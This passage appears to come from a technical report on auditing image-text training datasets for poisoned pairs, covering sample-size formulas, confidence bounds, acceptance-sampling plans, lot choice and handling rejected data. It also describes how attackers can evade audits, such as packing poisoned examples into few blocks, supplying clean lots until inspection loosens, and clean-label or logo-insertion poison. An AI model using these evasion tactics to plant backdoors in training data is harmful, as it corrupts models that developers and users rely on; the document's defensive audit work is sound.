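Some images are repeated more than others in a dataset, and duplicate rows are the simplest case. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that one link to an all-white image appears 27,162 times in LAION-2B-en. The list used for sampling should contain that image once if the developer removes duplicates before training, and all 27,162 rows otherwise.

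Developers may also show the model some pairs more often on purpose. Suppose training uses 40 million high-quality pairs ten times each and the other 360 million once, or 760 million showings in total. An auditor who cares about what the model sees can sample showings instead of pairs, which makes each high-quality pair ten times as likely to be drawn as any other pair. If the 40,000 poisoned pairs are all high-quality ones, 30,000 draws will hit them about 16 times on average, compared with three times when sampling pairs. If they are all among the rest, the average is only 1.6, and the detection probability is 79% instead of the 95% from sampling pairs.

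To estimate *D* from such a sample, the auditor has to correct for the weighting by counting each poisoned pair found in the high-quality group as about 2,500 pairs and each one found in the rest as about 25,000.

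## Sample sizes for finding at least one poisoned pair

Once an auditor can draw pairs at random from a frozen list, the sample size depends on the size of the dataset, the design number and the risk the auditor will accept of missing every poisoned pair. Veterinary epidemiologists plan disease surveys the same way, with a "design prevalence" in place of the design number, as Stevenson explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021).

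The calculation is easiest for a simple random sample checked by an inspector who flags every poisoned pair and no clean ones. Real inspectors miss some poisoned pairs, so the sample sizes that follow are minimums.

### The chance of missing every poisoned pair

Suppose a dataset has ten pairs, two of them poisoned, and the auditor draws three. The first pair drawn is clean with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine pairs are clean, so the second is clean with probability 7/9. If that one is also clean, the third is clean with probability 6/8. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the sample misses both poisoned pairs 46.7% of the time and finds at least one 53.3% of the time.

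For any dataset, the chance of missing all the poisoned pairs is a product of *n* such fractions:

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is a case of the *hypergeometric distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible number of poisoned pairs in the sample when the auditor draws pairs without putting them back. The probability of exactly *x* poisoned pairs is C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n), where C(D, x) is the number of ways to choose *x* items from *D*. Setting *x* to zero gives the product above.

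Following the poisoned pairs instead of the draws gives the same answer. A sample of three leaves out seven of the ten pairs. The first poisoned pair is left out with probability 7/10 and the second is then left out with probability 6/9, so the sample misses both with probability 0.467. This means *n* and *D* are interchangeable in the formula. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, a sample of 1,000 is as likely to include at least one of 1.2 million poisoned pairs as a sample of 1.2 million is to include at least one of 1,000.

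A computer can easily evaluate the exact formula, but three approximations are simpler to rearrange:

| Formula for the chance of missing everything | Result for the ten pairs | Safe when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (hypergeometric) | 46.7% | always |
| (1 − n/N)^D | 49.0% | the poisoned pairs are a small share of the dataset |
| (1 − D/N)^n (binomial) | 51.2% | the sample is a small share of the dataset |
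| exp(−nD/N) (Poisson) | 54.9% | both are small shares |

The binomial formula assumes sampling with replacement, so the chance of drawing a clean pair stays at 1 − D/N on every draw. The formula above it assumes that each poisoned pair escapes the sample independently of the others. The Poisson formula is the binomial formula with 1 − D/N replaced by exp(−D/N), which is almost equal to it when D/N is tiny.

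All three approximations overstate the chance of missing every poisoned pair. The fractions in the exact product shrink slightly with each draw, while the binomial formula uses the first fraction every time. An auditor who relies on an approximation will therefore inspect more pairs than necessary, never too few. With 30,000 draws and 40,000 poisoned pairs in 400 million, all three give 4.98%, and the difference from the exact value is negligible.

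The difference matters when the sample is a large part of the dataset. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* describes a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. For a 95% chance of finding an infected animal, an inspector with a perfect test has to check 63 animals by the exact formula and 99 by the binomial formula.

The IPPC recommends the hypergeometric distribution for small lots and the binomial or Poisson for large ones. That works for border inspections, but the choice should depend on the share of the lot sampled. If three of 3 million pairs are poisoned, the binomial formula overestimates the sample needed, even though the lot is huge. It gives a sample of all but about 4,000 pairs, when inspecting 63% of them, or 1.9 million, would be enough.

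### Sample sizes for the running example

To find the sample size, the auditor chooses an acceptable chance of missing everything, *a*, and sets (1 − n/N)^D equal to it. Taking the *D*th root of both sides and rearranging gives

n ≈ N × (1 − a^(1/D))

For a 95% detection probability, *a* is 0.05. With a design number of 40,000, the term in brackets is 0.0000749, and multiplying it by 400 million gives 29,956 pairs. The last column below assumes five seconds per pair, as in the earlier estimate for reviewing whole datasets.

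| Design number | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% | Share of dataset (95%) | Inspection time (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 0.0075% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.3% | 11 months for one person |
| 250 | 4.8 million | 7.3 million | 1.2% | 3.7 person-years |

One person can do the smallest audit in about a week. The largest would take a small team a year, which a big developer could afford but a university group probably couldn't.

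Raising the confidence level increases the sample size much less than lowering the design number does. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 54% more pairs, and even 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many as 95%, while lowering the design number from 40,000 to 1,000 takes 40 times as many. An auditor with a little money left over will usually learn more by lowering the design number at 95% confidence than by raising the confidence to 99%, since nobody knows how few poisoned pairs an attacker needs.

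### How the sample grows with the dataset

The Poisson formula shows most clearly how the size of the dataset comes in. Setting exp(−nD/N) to 0.05 gives

n ≈ 3 × N/D

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies this to a fixed poisoning rate, for which N/D never changes, and to a fixed number of poisoned pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Sample to detect a rate of 0.01% | Sample to detect 250 poisoned pairs |
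|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 29,800 | 39,500 |
| Running example | 400 million | 30,000 | 4.8 million |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 30,000 | 70 million |
| DataComp CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 30,000 | 152 million |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | 30,000 | 1.2 billion |

The two kinds of target require samples of similar size for Conceptual Captions, but for CommonPool the sample sizes differ by a factor of 5,000. Inspecting 152 million pairs at five seconds each would take about 118 person-years.

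An opinion poll estimates a share, so a poll of a large country doesn't need many more respondents than a poll of a small one. The column of 30,000s likewise assumes that the share of poisoned pairs stays the same as the dataset grows. But if the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found for text also holds for image-text models, an attack can succeed with a smaller share of a larger dataset, and an auditor who keeps sampling 30,000 pairs becomes less likely to find a poisoned one.

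### What a clean sample rules out

After a clean sample, the auditor can turn the question round and ask how much poison could still be there. The usual answer is an upper limit: the highest poisoning rate at which a clean sample would still have had a 5% chance of occurring. If the rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the exact limit for a small sample from a large dataset:

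p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses this formula for side effects that have not appeared in a small trial. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30. For a sample of 30, it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

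The classic source for the rule of three is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In the example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could cause serious reactions up to 12 times as often as the old one.

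For the running example, the auditor multiplies the limit by 400 million. The last three columns show how likely the auditor was to find at least one poisoned pair in the same sample at each design number.

| Pairs inspected, none poisoned | 95% upper limit on *D* | 40,000 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 million (0.3%) | 9.5% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 40,000 (0.01%) | 95% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
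| 1 million | 1,200 (0.0003%) | over 99.99% | 92% | 47% |

Finding no poisoned pairs in a sample of 1,000 rules out only gross contamination, such as a supplier filling 1% of the dataset with altered images, and provides almost no evidence about a deliberate attack. Even a million clean pairs are slightly too few to rule out 1,000 poisoned ones with 95% confidence, and an attacker who inserted 250 would have had a slightly better than even chance of escaping detection.

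A clean sample of 30,000 pairs can come from a dataset with 30,000 poisoned pairs or from one with none. The upper limit is 40,000 either way, so it is not an estimate of how much poison there is. A similar problem arises in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for using the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are.

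### Limits after a few finds

If the sample does contain poisoned pairs, the auditor can still work out an upper limit. The standard method is the *Clopper–Pearson* limit, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It is the poisoning rate at which a sample would contain as few finds as the auditor saw, or fewer, only 5% of the time. With no finds, this is the formula above. With one find, the auditor adds the chance of exactly one to the chance of none and solves

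(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.7/n. For larger numbers of finds, the equation gets longer, but any statistics package can solve it. These are the results for a sample of 30,000 from the running example:

| Poisoned pairs found | Best single estimate of *D* | 95% upper limit on *D* | Multiplier in place of 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 13,000 | 63,000 | 4.7 |
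| 2 | 27,000 | 84,000 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 103,000 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 67,000 | 140,000 | 10.5 |

Finding one poisoned pair raises the limit by more than half. It also shows that the dataset contains poison, provided the inspector is right about that pair. The limits apply when the auditor inspects the whole planned sample, even after finding one.

Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval by default, with a 2.5% risk of error at each end. If the audit finds no poisoned pairs, the upper end is about 3.7/n, or 49,000 poisoned pairs, compared with 40,000 for a one-sided 95% bound. If it finds three, the two-sided interval runs from about 8,000 to 117,000. Both methods are correct but serve slightly different purposes, so an audit report should state which one it uses.

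The Clopper–Pearson method assumes the auditor puts each pair back before drawing the next. This makes the limit a little too high when the sample is a large share of the dataset. Using the hypergeometric distribution avoids this error, but the difference is too small to matter for a sample of 30,000 pairs from 400 million.

### The Bayesian reading

An upper limit of 40,000 doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability of fewer than 40,000 poisoned pairs. To calculate that probability, the auditor needs a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what they believed about the poisoning rate before seeing the sample. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the sample to give a *posterior*, which describes what the auditor should believe afterwards.

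The beta distribution is a convenient choice of prior. Winkler and colleagues explain that a Beta(*u*, *v*) prior carries the same information as having already seen *u* cases in *u* + *v* trials. Seeing *n* clean pairs adds *n* to *v*, so the posterior is Beta(*u*, *v* + *n*).

Suppose the auditor starts with a Beta(1, 9,999) prior, as if one of 10,000 pairs inspected earlier had been poisoned. The average poisoning rate under this prior is 0.01%, or 40,000 poisoned pairs in the running example. After 30,000 clean pairs, the posterior is Beta(1, 39,999). The average rate falls to one in 40,000, or 10,000 poisoned pairs, and there is a 95% probability that *D* is below about 30,000. This bound is lower than the 40,000 from the rule of three because the prior contributes the equivalent of another 10,000 pairs.

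That prior is a poor fit for poisoning, though. It gives a 97.5% probability to more than 1,000 poisoned pairs before the audit and still 90% after it, and it leaves no room for a dataset with none at all. An auditor who thinks most datasets are clean can build this into the prior. Say the probability of a clean dataset is 90%, and the Beta(1, 9,999) distribution describes the other 10%. A clean dataset always produces a clean sample. A dataset from the other group does so 25% of the time on average (9,999/39,999). After 30,000 clean pairs, the probability that the dataset is clean is

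0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 97.3%

and the probability of more than 1,000 poisoned pairs has fallen from 9.8% to 2.4%. If the auditor had started at 50% instead of 90%, the same sample would have given an 80% probability of a clean dataset.

Winkler and colleagues show that a "noninformative" prior, one meant to reflect no opinion about the poisoning rate, doesn't avoid this dependence when a sample contains no cases, because the standard candidates give different answers. For 30,000 clean pairs, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a 95% limit of about 40,000 poisoned pairs, nearly the same as the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5), an equally accepted choice, gives about 26,000. Both priors are also implausible, since they put half their probability on poisoning rates above 50%, or more than 200 million poisoned pairs.

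Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state what they really believe and report the whole posterior. This is good advice for a developer deciding whether to train on a dataset, because the decision depends on how likely poison is. The advice suits a published audit less well, since a supplier and a buyer may start from very different beliefs and can each apply their own prior to the published figures.

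They also warn that an upper limit can mislead when used as a cautious guess in a later calculation. A screening programme had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that limit gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. A rate of 1 in 14,000, the average of a posterior based on expert advice, gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the illness look less likely. An auditor could make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a detector and then dismissing a flagged pair.

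### The same formula in other audits

Computer scientists use this mathematics to check files that somebody else stores. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), Ateniese, Burns and colleagues proposed a way for a customer to test whether a storage company still has a file, without downloading it. Before uploading the file, the customer computes a short tag for each block, and later asks the company for proof that it holds some randomly chosen blocks. The company can't realistically fake the proof, so the check almost always detects a missing block if that block is in the sample.

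A longer version of the work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example with 10,000 blocks. If the company has corrupted 1% of them, checking 460 blocks detects the corruption more than 99% of the time. Checking 460 blocks is also enough for any larger file, as long as 1% of its blocks are corrupted. In the running example, 1% would be four million poisoned pairs, 100 times the largest design number.

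Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that spot checks work badly when only a few blocks are corrupt. They solve this by storing extra data from which the customer can reconstruct a few lost blocks. An attacker then has to corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage, and the spot check will probably catch that. An ordinary training set has no such protection. A thousand altered images were enough to change a model trained on LAION-400M, and a spot check of 460 pairs would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

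*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to fine-tuning. A customer supplies the data, and a cloud company uses it to train an existing model further, often without letting the customer see the model's parameters. The paper's system, AFTUNE, divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The cloud company records hashes of the values that enter and leave each block. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random, and secure hardware repeats their calculations to check whether the results match.

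If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten gives a detection probability of about 65%. The binomial formula gives 65.1%, while approximating the probability of missing every tampered block as (1 − n/N)^D gives a detection probability of 63.4%. The second approximation is less accurate here because the tampered blocks are a much larger share of the total than the sample is.

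Jin and colleagues also calculate the chance of catching a company that slips 1,401 poisoned examples into the training run. These examples fit into as few as 22 blocks, in which case checking 10% of the blocks where training data enter the model would expose the attack 90% of the time. *D* is 22 here because the customer samples blocks, not examples. If the examples were spread over 100 blocks, the same check would almost never miss them, so the attacker does best by packing them together.

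AFTUNE compares the training run with the data that the customer supplied. It can't detect poison that was in those data from the start.

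## Accepting or rejecting a dataset by lot sampling

Developers can use acceptance sampling to decide whether to train on a dataset. A *lot* is the data that the auditor accepts or rejects as a whole, whether the full dataset, one supplier's delivery or a single shard. The auditor accepts the lot if the number of poisoned pairs in the sample is no greater than the acceptance number, *c*, and otherwise rejects it.

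### From telephone parts to training data

Lot sampling comes from Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) wanted to cap the buyer's risk of accepting a bad lot while inspecting as few parts as possible. The Second World War greatly advanced the method because the armed forces had to check the quality of war material, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). The last revision of the US military's tables, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (Department of Defense, 1989), covers "data or records" as well as components and stored supplies. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1995 in favour of civilian versions. The international version is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), now in its third edition.

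These documents share a vocabulary that carries over to datasets:

| Term | Meaning for a dataset | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance number (*c*) | The most poisoned pairs the sample can contain if the dataset is to pass | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Lot tolerance | A poisoning rate so high that the buyer wants such a dataset to fail almost every time | 0.01% (40,000 pairs) |
| Consumer's risk | The chance that a dataset at the lot tolerance passes anyway | 5% |
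| Acceptable quality limit (AQL) | The highest average rate a supplier can deliver and still expect most datasets to pass | 0.001% (4,000 pairs) |
| Producer's risk | The chance that a dataset at the AQL fails | 3% to 26%, depending on the plan |

The lot tolerance is the design number written as a rate. If the acceptance number is zero, the consumer's risk is 100% minus the detection probability. The AQL and the producer's risk are new, and they protect a supplier from having a good enough lot rejected because of an unlucky sample.

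The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% as the customary producer's risk and 10% as the customary consumer's risk. The running example keeps the consumer's risk at 5% to match the 95% detection probability used so far. With a consumer's risk of 10%, the smallest sample would shrink from 30,000 pairs to 23,000.

### Three plans with the same consumer's risk

Raising the acceptance number *c* makes a plan more lenient unless the sample grows too. To have only a 5% chance of accepting a dataset with 40,000 poisoned pairs, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 pairs with *c* = 0, 47,400 with *c* = 1 and 63,000 with *c* = 2.

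To calculate how often other datasets pass, let *m* be the average number of poisoned pairs in the sample, *nD*/*N*. The Poisson approximation gives

P(pass) = exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^c/c!)

When the plan with *c* = 1 is applied to a dataset at the AQL, with 4,000 poisoned pairs, *m* is 47,400 × 4,000 / 400 million, or 0.474. The chance of finding no poisoned pairs is 62% and the chance of finding exactly one is 30%, so the dataset passes 92% of the time.

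Repeating this for every possible poisoning rate gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. These are some points on the three curves:

| Poisoned pairs in the dataset | *c* = 0, 30,000 inspected | *c* = 1, 47,400 inspected | *c* = 2, 63,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.00025%) | 93% pass | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 4,000 (0.001%) | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 10,000 (0.0025%) | 47% | 67% | 79% |
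| 20,000 (0.005%) | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 40,000 (0.01%) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 80,000 (0.02%) | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerated rate and then drop to zero, but only full inspection achieves this. A larger sample with a higher acceptance number comes closer. The producer's risk falls from 26% under the first plan to 3% under the last. This reduction is why industrial buyers often allow a few defects in the sample.

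Allowing some defects in the sample can also reduce the total amount of inspection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, assumed that inspectors check every remaining item in a failed lot, so failing good lots creates a lot of extra work. In their example, lots of 1,000 parts have a lot tolerance of 3% and usually contain 0.45% defects. With *c* = 0, the sample is only 75 parts, but so many lots fail that inspectors check an average of 340 parts per lot. With *c* = 2, the sample is 170 parts and the average drops to 205, the lowest of any plan.

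### Whether to allow any poison in the sample

The same reasoning favors a surprisingly lenient plan in the running example. Suppose datasets normally contain 4,000 poisoned pairs and the auditor inspects every pair in any dataset that fails. The plan with *c* = 0 then requires about 104 million inspections on average. The plan that requires the fewest, about 153,000, samples 144,000 pairs and accepts the dataset if at most eight are poisoned. But eight poisoned pairs in a sample of that size suggest that the dataset contains about 22,000, far more than the 1,000 that changed a model trained on LAION-400M.

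The calculation is wrong because it treats 4,000 poisoned pairs as acceptable. A few defective screws in a large delivery do limited damage, and the damage grows roughly in proportion to their number. But poisoned pairs can combine to plant a backdoor, and a few hundred may be enough. Rejecting a dataset that contains 4,000 of them is therefore fair to the supplier.

Even *c* = 2 is hard to defend, because an auditor could accept a dataset that the sample had shown to be dangerous. Two confirmed poisoned pairs in a sample of 63,000 suggest about 12,700 in the dataset, with a 95% lower limit of about 2,300.

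An auditor who can inspect 63,000 pairs should therefore do so and keep the acceptance number at zero. A dataset with 10,000 poisoned pairs would then pass 21% of the time instead of 79%.

The US military came to a similar view about weapon parts. Liuzza and Pap, two Army quality specialists, explain in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* (1999) that the Department of Defense removed AQLs from its specifications in 1986 and now accepts a lot outright only if the sample has no defects. The department wanted defect rates of roughly 1 to 100 per million. One defect in a modest sample is evidence that the rate is higher, and suppliers learn that defects are acceptable if the plan allows one. The running example's lot tolerance of 0.01% is 100 per million, the upper end of that range.

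Liuzza and Pap concede that plans with higher acceptance numbers are better at separating good lots from bad ones. This matters for accidental defects such as mismatched captions. Suppose a developer can tolerate 1% mismatched captions but not 2%. With *c* = 0, a sample of 149 pairs limits the consumer's risk to 5%, but the plan would reject 78% of datasets with 1% mismatched captions. A plan with about 1,570 pairs and an acceptance number of 22 would reject only 5% of them.

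The auditor can use both rules on the same sample. The military tables allowed separate limits for different classes of defect. Critical defects were those likely to make a product dangerous or stop a major system from working. Unlike mismatched captions, poisoned pairs belong in the critical class.

Any scrape of 400 million web pairs may well include a little poison, perhaps left over from an attack on somebody else, but a few stray pairs would rarely trigger a limit of zero. If there were 100 of them, a sample of 30,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any. Finding one also need not mean rejecting the dataset. Under the military's newer rules, Liuzza and Pap explain, a buyer who finds a defect withholds acceptance while the two sides decide whether to reject, screen or rework the lot.

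An acceptance number of zero applies only to confirmed poisoned pairs. If the inspector or detector raises false alarms, flagged pairs need to be checked before they count against the dataset, or almost every large dataset will be rejected.

### Giving a dataset a second chance

In *double sampling*, the auditor starts with a smaller sample and draws another only if the result is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for lots of 1,000 items. The inspector first checks 88 items, rather than the 134 required by a single-sampling plan that allows up to three defects. The lot passes with one defect or none and fails with four or more. With two or three, the inspector checks another 88 items and passes the lot if the two samples contain at most four defects in total. Both plans have nearly the same operating characteristic curve, but the double plan needs fewer inspections on average.

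In a comparable plan for the running example, the auditor first draws 31,300 pairs. The auditor accepts the dataset if none is poisoned and rejects it if two or more are. If exactly one is poisoned, the auditor draws another 31,300 and accepts the dataset only if all of them are clean.

With 40,000 poisoned pairs in the dataset, the first sample is clean 4.4% of the time. It contains exactly one poisoned pair 13.7% of the time, and the second sample is clean in 4.4% of those cases, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. The consumer's risk is therefore 5%, the same as for a single sample of 47,400 with *c* = 1. For a dataset at the AQL, the auditor needs the second sample 23% of the time and inspects 38,500 pairs on average, 19% fewer than the single sample requires. This is within the 10% to 50% reduction that Dodge and Romig report for the most useful parts of their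 tables.

They also noticed that people like double sampling for psychological reasons, because it gives another chance to a lot that narrowly failed. This is a drawback when the poison is deliberate, because the auditor can accept a dataset after finding a poisoned pair. The plan saves work compared with *c* = 1, but a single sample of 30,000 with *c* = 0 is smaller and stricter. Double sampling is more useful for accidental defects, where a borderline result reflects a borderline dataset. Wald's sequential test extends the idea by allowing a decision after every pair.

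### Screening every dataset that fails

Dodge and Romig's plans use *rectifying inspection*, in which inspectors check every item in a failed lot and replace the defective ones. Few defects remain after inspection when lots are very bad, because they nearly always fail and are cleaned, or when lots are very good, because they had few defects to begin with. The average fraction of defective items remaining after inspection is highest at some defect rate in between, and that maximum is the *average outgoing quality limit*.

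If the sample is a tiny part of the dataset, the average number of poisoned pairs left after inspection is *D* times the chance of passing. With *c* = 0 and a sample of 30,000, this average is highest when *D* is 13,300. Such a dataset passes 37% of the time, so the average is 0.37 × 13,300, or about 4,900. If the screening finds every poisoned pair, the long-run average can't exceed about 4,900 pairs per dataset, no matter how many poisoned pairs suppliers deliver.

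The figure of 4,900 is an average of two outcomes. A developer who trains on one dataset has a 63% chance that screening removes all the poison and a 37% chance that all 13,300 poisoned pairs remain. Dodge and Romig recommend limits on the average when parts from many lots are mixed in one storeroom, and limits on each lot when lots stay separate. A developer who merges hundreds of small deliveries is closer to the storeroom case. Even then, 4,900 poisoned pairs in 400 million is nearly five times the number known to be harmful.

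People can't check 400 million pairs by hand, so in practice screening means a full scan with an automated detector. The detector can miss poisoned pairs, but Dodge and Romig's guarantee assumes that inspection finds every defect.

### The limits of the published tables

The samples in standard tables of sampling plans are much too small for this audit, so an auditor has to calculate a plan instead. The strictest lot tolerance in the 1941 tables is 0.5%, which would be two million poisoned pairs in the running example, and the largest sample for it is 5,140. The largest samples in the military tables are 2,000 for normal inspection and 3,150 for the stricter "tightened" inspection. These tables put all lots of more than 500,000 items in the same size class, even a lot of 400 million.

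If a dataset of 400 million pairs contains 40,000 poisoned ones, a sample of 2,000 pairs has only an 18% chance of including any of them. If the sample contains none, the 95% upper confidence limit for the dataset is about 600,000 poisoned pairs, or 0.15%. The Department of Defense itself warned that the lot sampling tables were unsuitable where defect rates in the parts-per-million range are achievable.

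ISO also intends its tables for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, whereas a web scrape is usually a single lot drawn from a vast number of websites. For isolated lots, the Department of Defense advised users to choose a plan by its operating characteristic curve, the method used in the calculations above.

The ISO scheme is also meant to put economic and psychological pressure on producers to maintain quality. A supplier of licensed images might then check its sources more carefully, but an attacker who has bought an expired domain loses almost nothing if someone else's dataset fails an audit.

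Inspecting less when a supplier has a good record is riskier still. Under the military rules, ten accepted lots in a row could qualify a supplier for reduced inspection, if production was steady and the samples contained few enough defects. The 2026 ISO edition adds a procedure for skipping some lots. These rules make sense when past quality predicts future quality, but an attacker could deliver clean data until inspections become lighter and then poison a later lot. An auditor looking for deliberate poison should therefore inspect every delivery in full.

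### Choosing the lot

A limit of 0.01% corresponds to more poisoned pairs in a larger lot. It is 40,000 pairs for the whole dataset in the running example, but 100 pairs per shard if the auditor divides the dataset into 400 shards of a million pairs and applies the limit to each. The table assumes *c* = 0 and a detection probability of 95% for each lot.

| Lots | Pairs per lot | Poisoned pairs per lot at 0.01% | Sample per lot | Total inspected |
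|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 400 million | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 suppliers | 100 million | 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 40 batches | 10 million | 1,000 | 29,900 | 1.2 million |
| 400 shards | 1 million | 100 | 29,500 | 11.8 million |

Inspecting 11.8 million pairs would take one person about nine years, compared with 42 hours for the first row, but the auditor can catch far smaller attacks. If someone puts 100 poisoned pairs in one shard and none elsewhere, the sample of 30,000 from the whole dataset has a 0.7% chance of including one, while the shard-by-shard audit has a 95% chance.

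Most of that improvement, though, comes from inspecting more pairs rather than from dividing the data. A simple random sample of 11.8 million pairs from the whole dataset would also have a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 poisoned pairs, wherever they were. Similarly, the 1.2 million inspections for 40 batches match the sample size needed for a design number of 1,000 in the undivided dataset.

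Dividing the data lets the developer accept or reject each shard separately. If one shard fails, the developer can discard 0.25% of the dataset and keep the rest. However, the 95% chance of detection applies to each shard separately. If 20 shards hold 100 poisoned pairs each, one of them will pass on average, and the chance of catching all 20 is 36%.

Judging lots separately makes sense only if the lots differ. Dodge and Romig wanted each lot to consist of items made under the same conditions, so that a lot would not mix batches of different quality. For datasets, this suggests one lot per supplier, crawl or collection method. A shard of a shuffled dataset is a poor choice of lot because it mixes pairs from all the sources. If the auditor finds a poisoned pair in one shard, the other 399 probably contain similar pairs, so discarding that shard would leave most of the poison in place.

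In the running example, treating each of the four suppliers' deliveries as a separate lot would be a sensible compromise. Suppose one supplier's 100 million pairs include 10,000 poisoned ones and the other three deliveries are clean. A single sample of 30,000 from the whole dataset would detect the poison 53% of the time, while a sample of 30,000 from each supplier would detect it 95% of the time. The larger samples would add about three weeks of work for one person. If the suspected source is a single website, the lots would have to be much smaller, and a design for clustered poison is more practical.

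### What to do after a rejection

The developer should first quarantine the lot by stopping any training that uses it. They should also keep the audited copy unchanged, along with its hashes, because it is the evidence for every later step. Any model already trained on the data also needs testing.

The auditor should next find out how the poison got in by looking up the domain, supplier, download date and caption of each confirmed pair and searching the entire dataset for others that share them. This takes little work because a program can search the table of links without anybody looking at an image. Three poisoned pairs from one domain, for example, would justify removing every pair from that domain. Similarly, if a lot failed while still in production, the Department of Defense required the contractor to find and correct the cause before starting a new lot.

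If the search finds no common source, the developer can either screen the lot or discard it. Web data are often replaceable, and checking a shard of a million pairs by hand takes about nine months, so discarding the shard will usually take less work. For an entire dataset, the developer will probably prefer to scan all of it with a detector, then run another audit to look for poisoned examples the detector missed.

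Resubmitting a rejected dataset gives it another chance to pass, even if nothing has changed. A dataset with 10,000 poisoned pairs passes the plan with *c* = 0 about 47% of the time. If its supplier can submit it unchanged three times, with a new random sample each time, it has an 85% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should therefore refuse to retest a rejected lot until the supplier has documented what changed, and should keep the earlier finds on record.

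The renewed audit should also be stricter, because a confirmed attack makes further poison more likely. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, which replaced the older tables in military contracts, sampling restarts at the tightened level after the government suspends acceptance. For a dataset, this could mean lowering the design number from 40,000 to 1,000 and inspecting 1.2 million pairs.

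The sample has to be a new one, drawn from the cleaned copy with a new seed. The clean pairs from the first sample can't be reused, even though the auditor has already inspected them, because the developer chose what to remove by looking at the poisoned pairs in that sample. Once those are removed, the rest of the sample is clean even if the dataset still contains thousands of poisoned pairs from a source that the sample missed.

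## Methods for recognising a poisoned pair

The sample sizes and acceptance rules so far assume that inspectors make no mistakes. The error rate of real inspectors, whether people or programs, depends mainly on the evidence they use. This can be the pair on its own, the data around it, an older copy of it, or a model's response to it.

Most automated detectors give each pair a suspicion score and flag the pairs above a threshold. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of poisoned pairs it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean pairs it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers often report the *ROC area* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect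 ranking gives 100%.

### Reading pairs by eye

A person can check whether the caption describes the picture and whether the picture contains anything odd. This works for crude poison, such as a lighthouse captioned as a teapot, but works badly for *clean-label* poison, where the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. Because the caption fits the picture, the only evidence is the trigger, which may be a distortion too slight to notice in five seconds.

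Inspectors need explicit instructions to look for repeated marks and objects as well as wrong captions. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a way to make image generators add a brand's logo to their pictures. Its human reviewers could accept a training image or reject it because the text or style didn't match. A reviewer who saw a small logo on a mug would have no reason to reject the image on either ground.

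Re-annotating examples doesn't always reveal poisoning. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes poisoned preference data, in which each record marks which of two generated images better suits a prompt. Blind re-annotation matched the attacker's intended answer for 91.67% of the poisoned records, because the images did fit their prompts.

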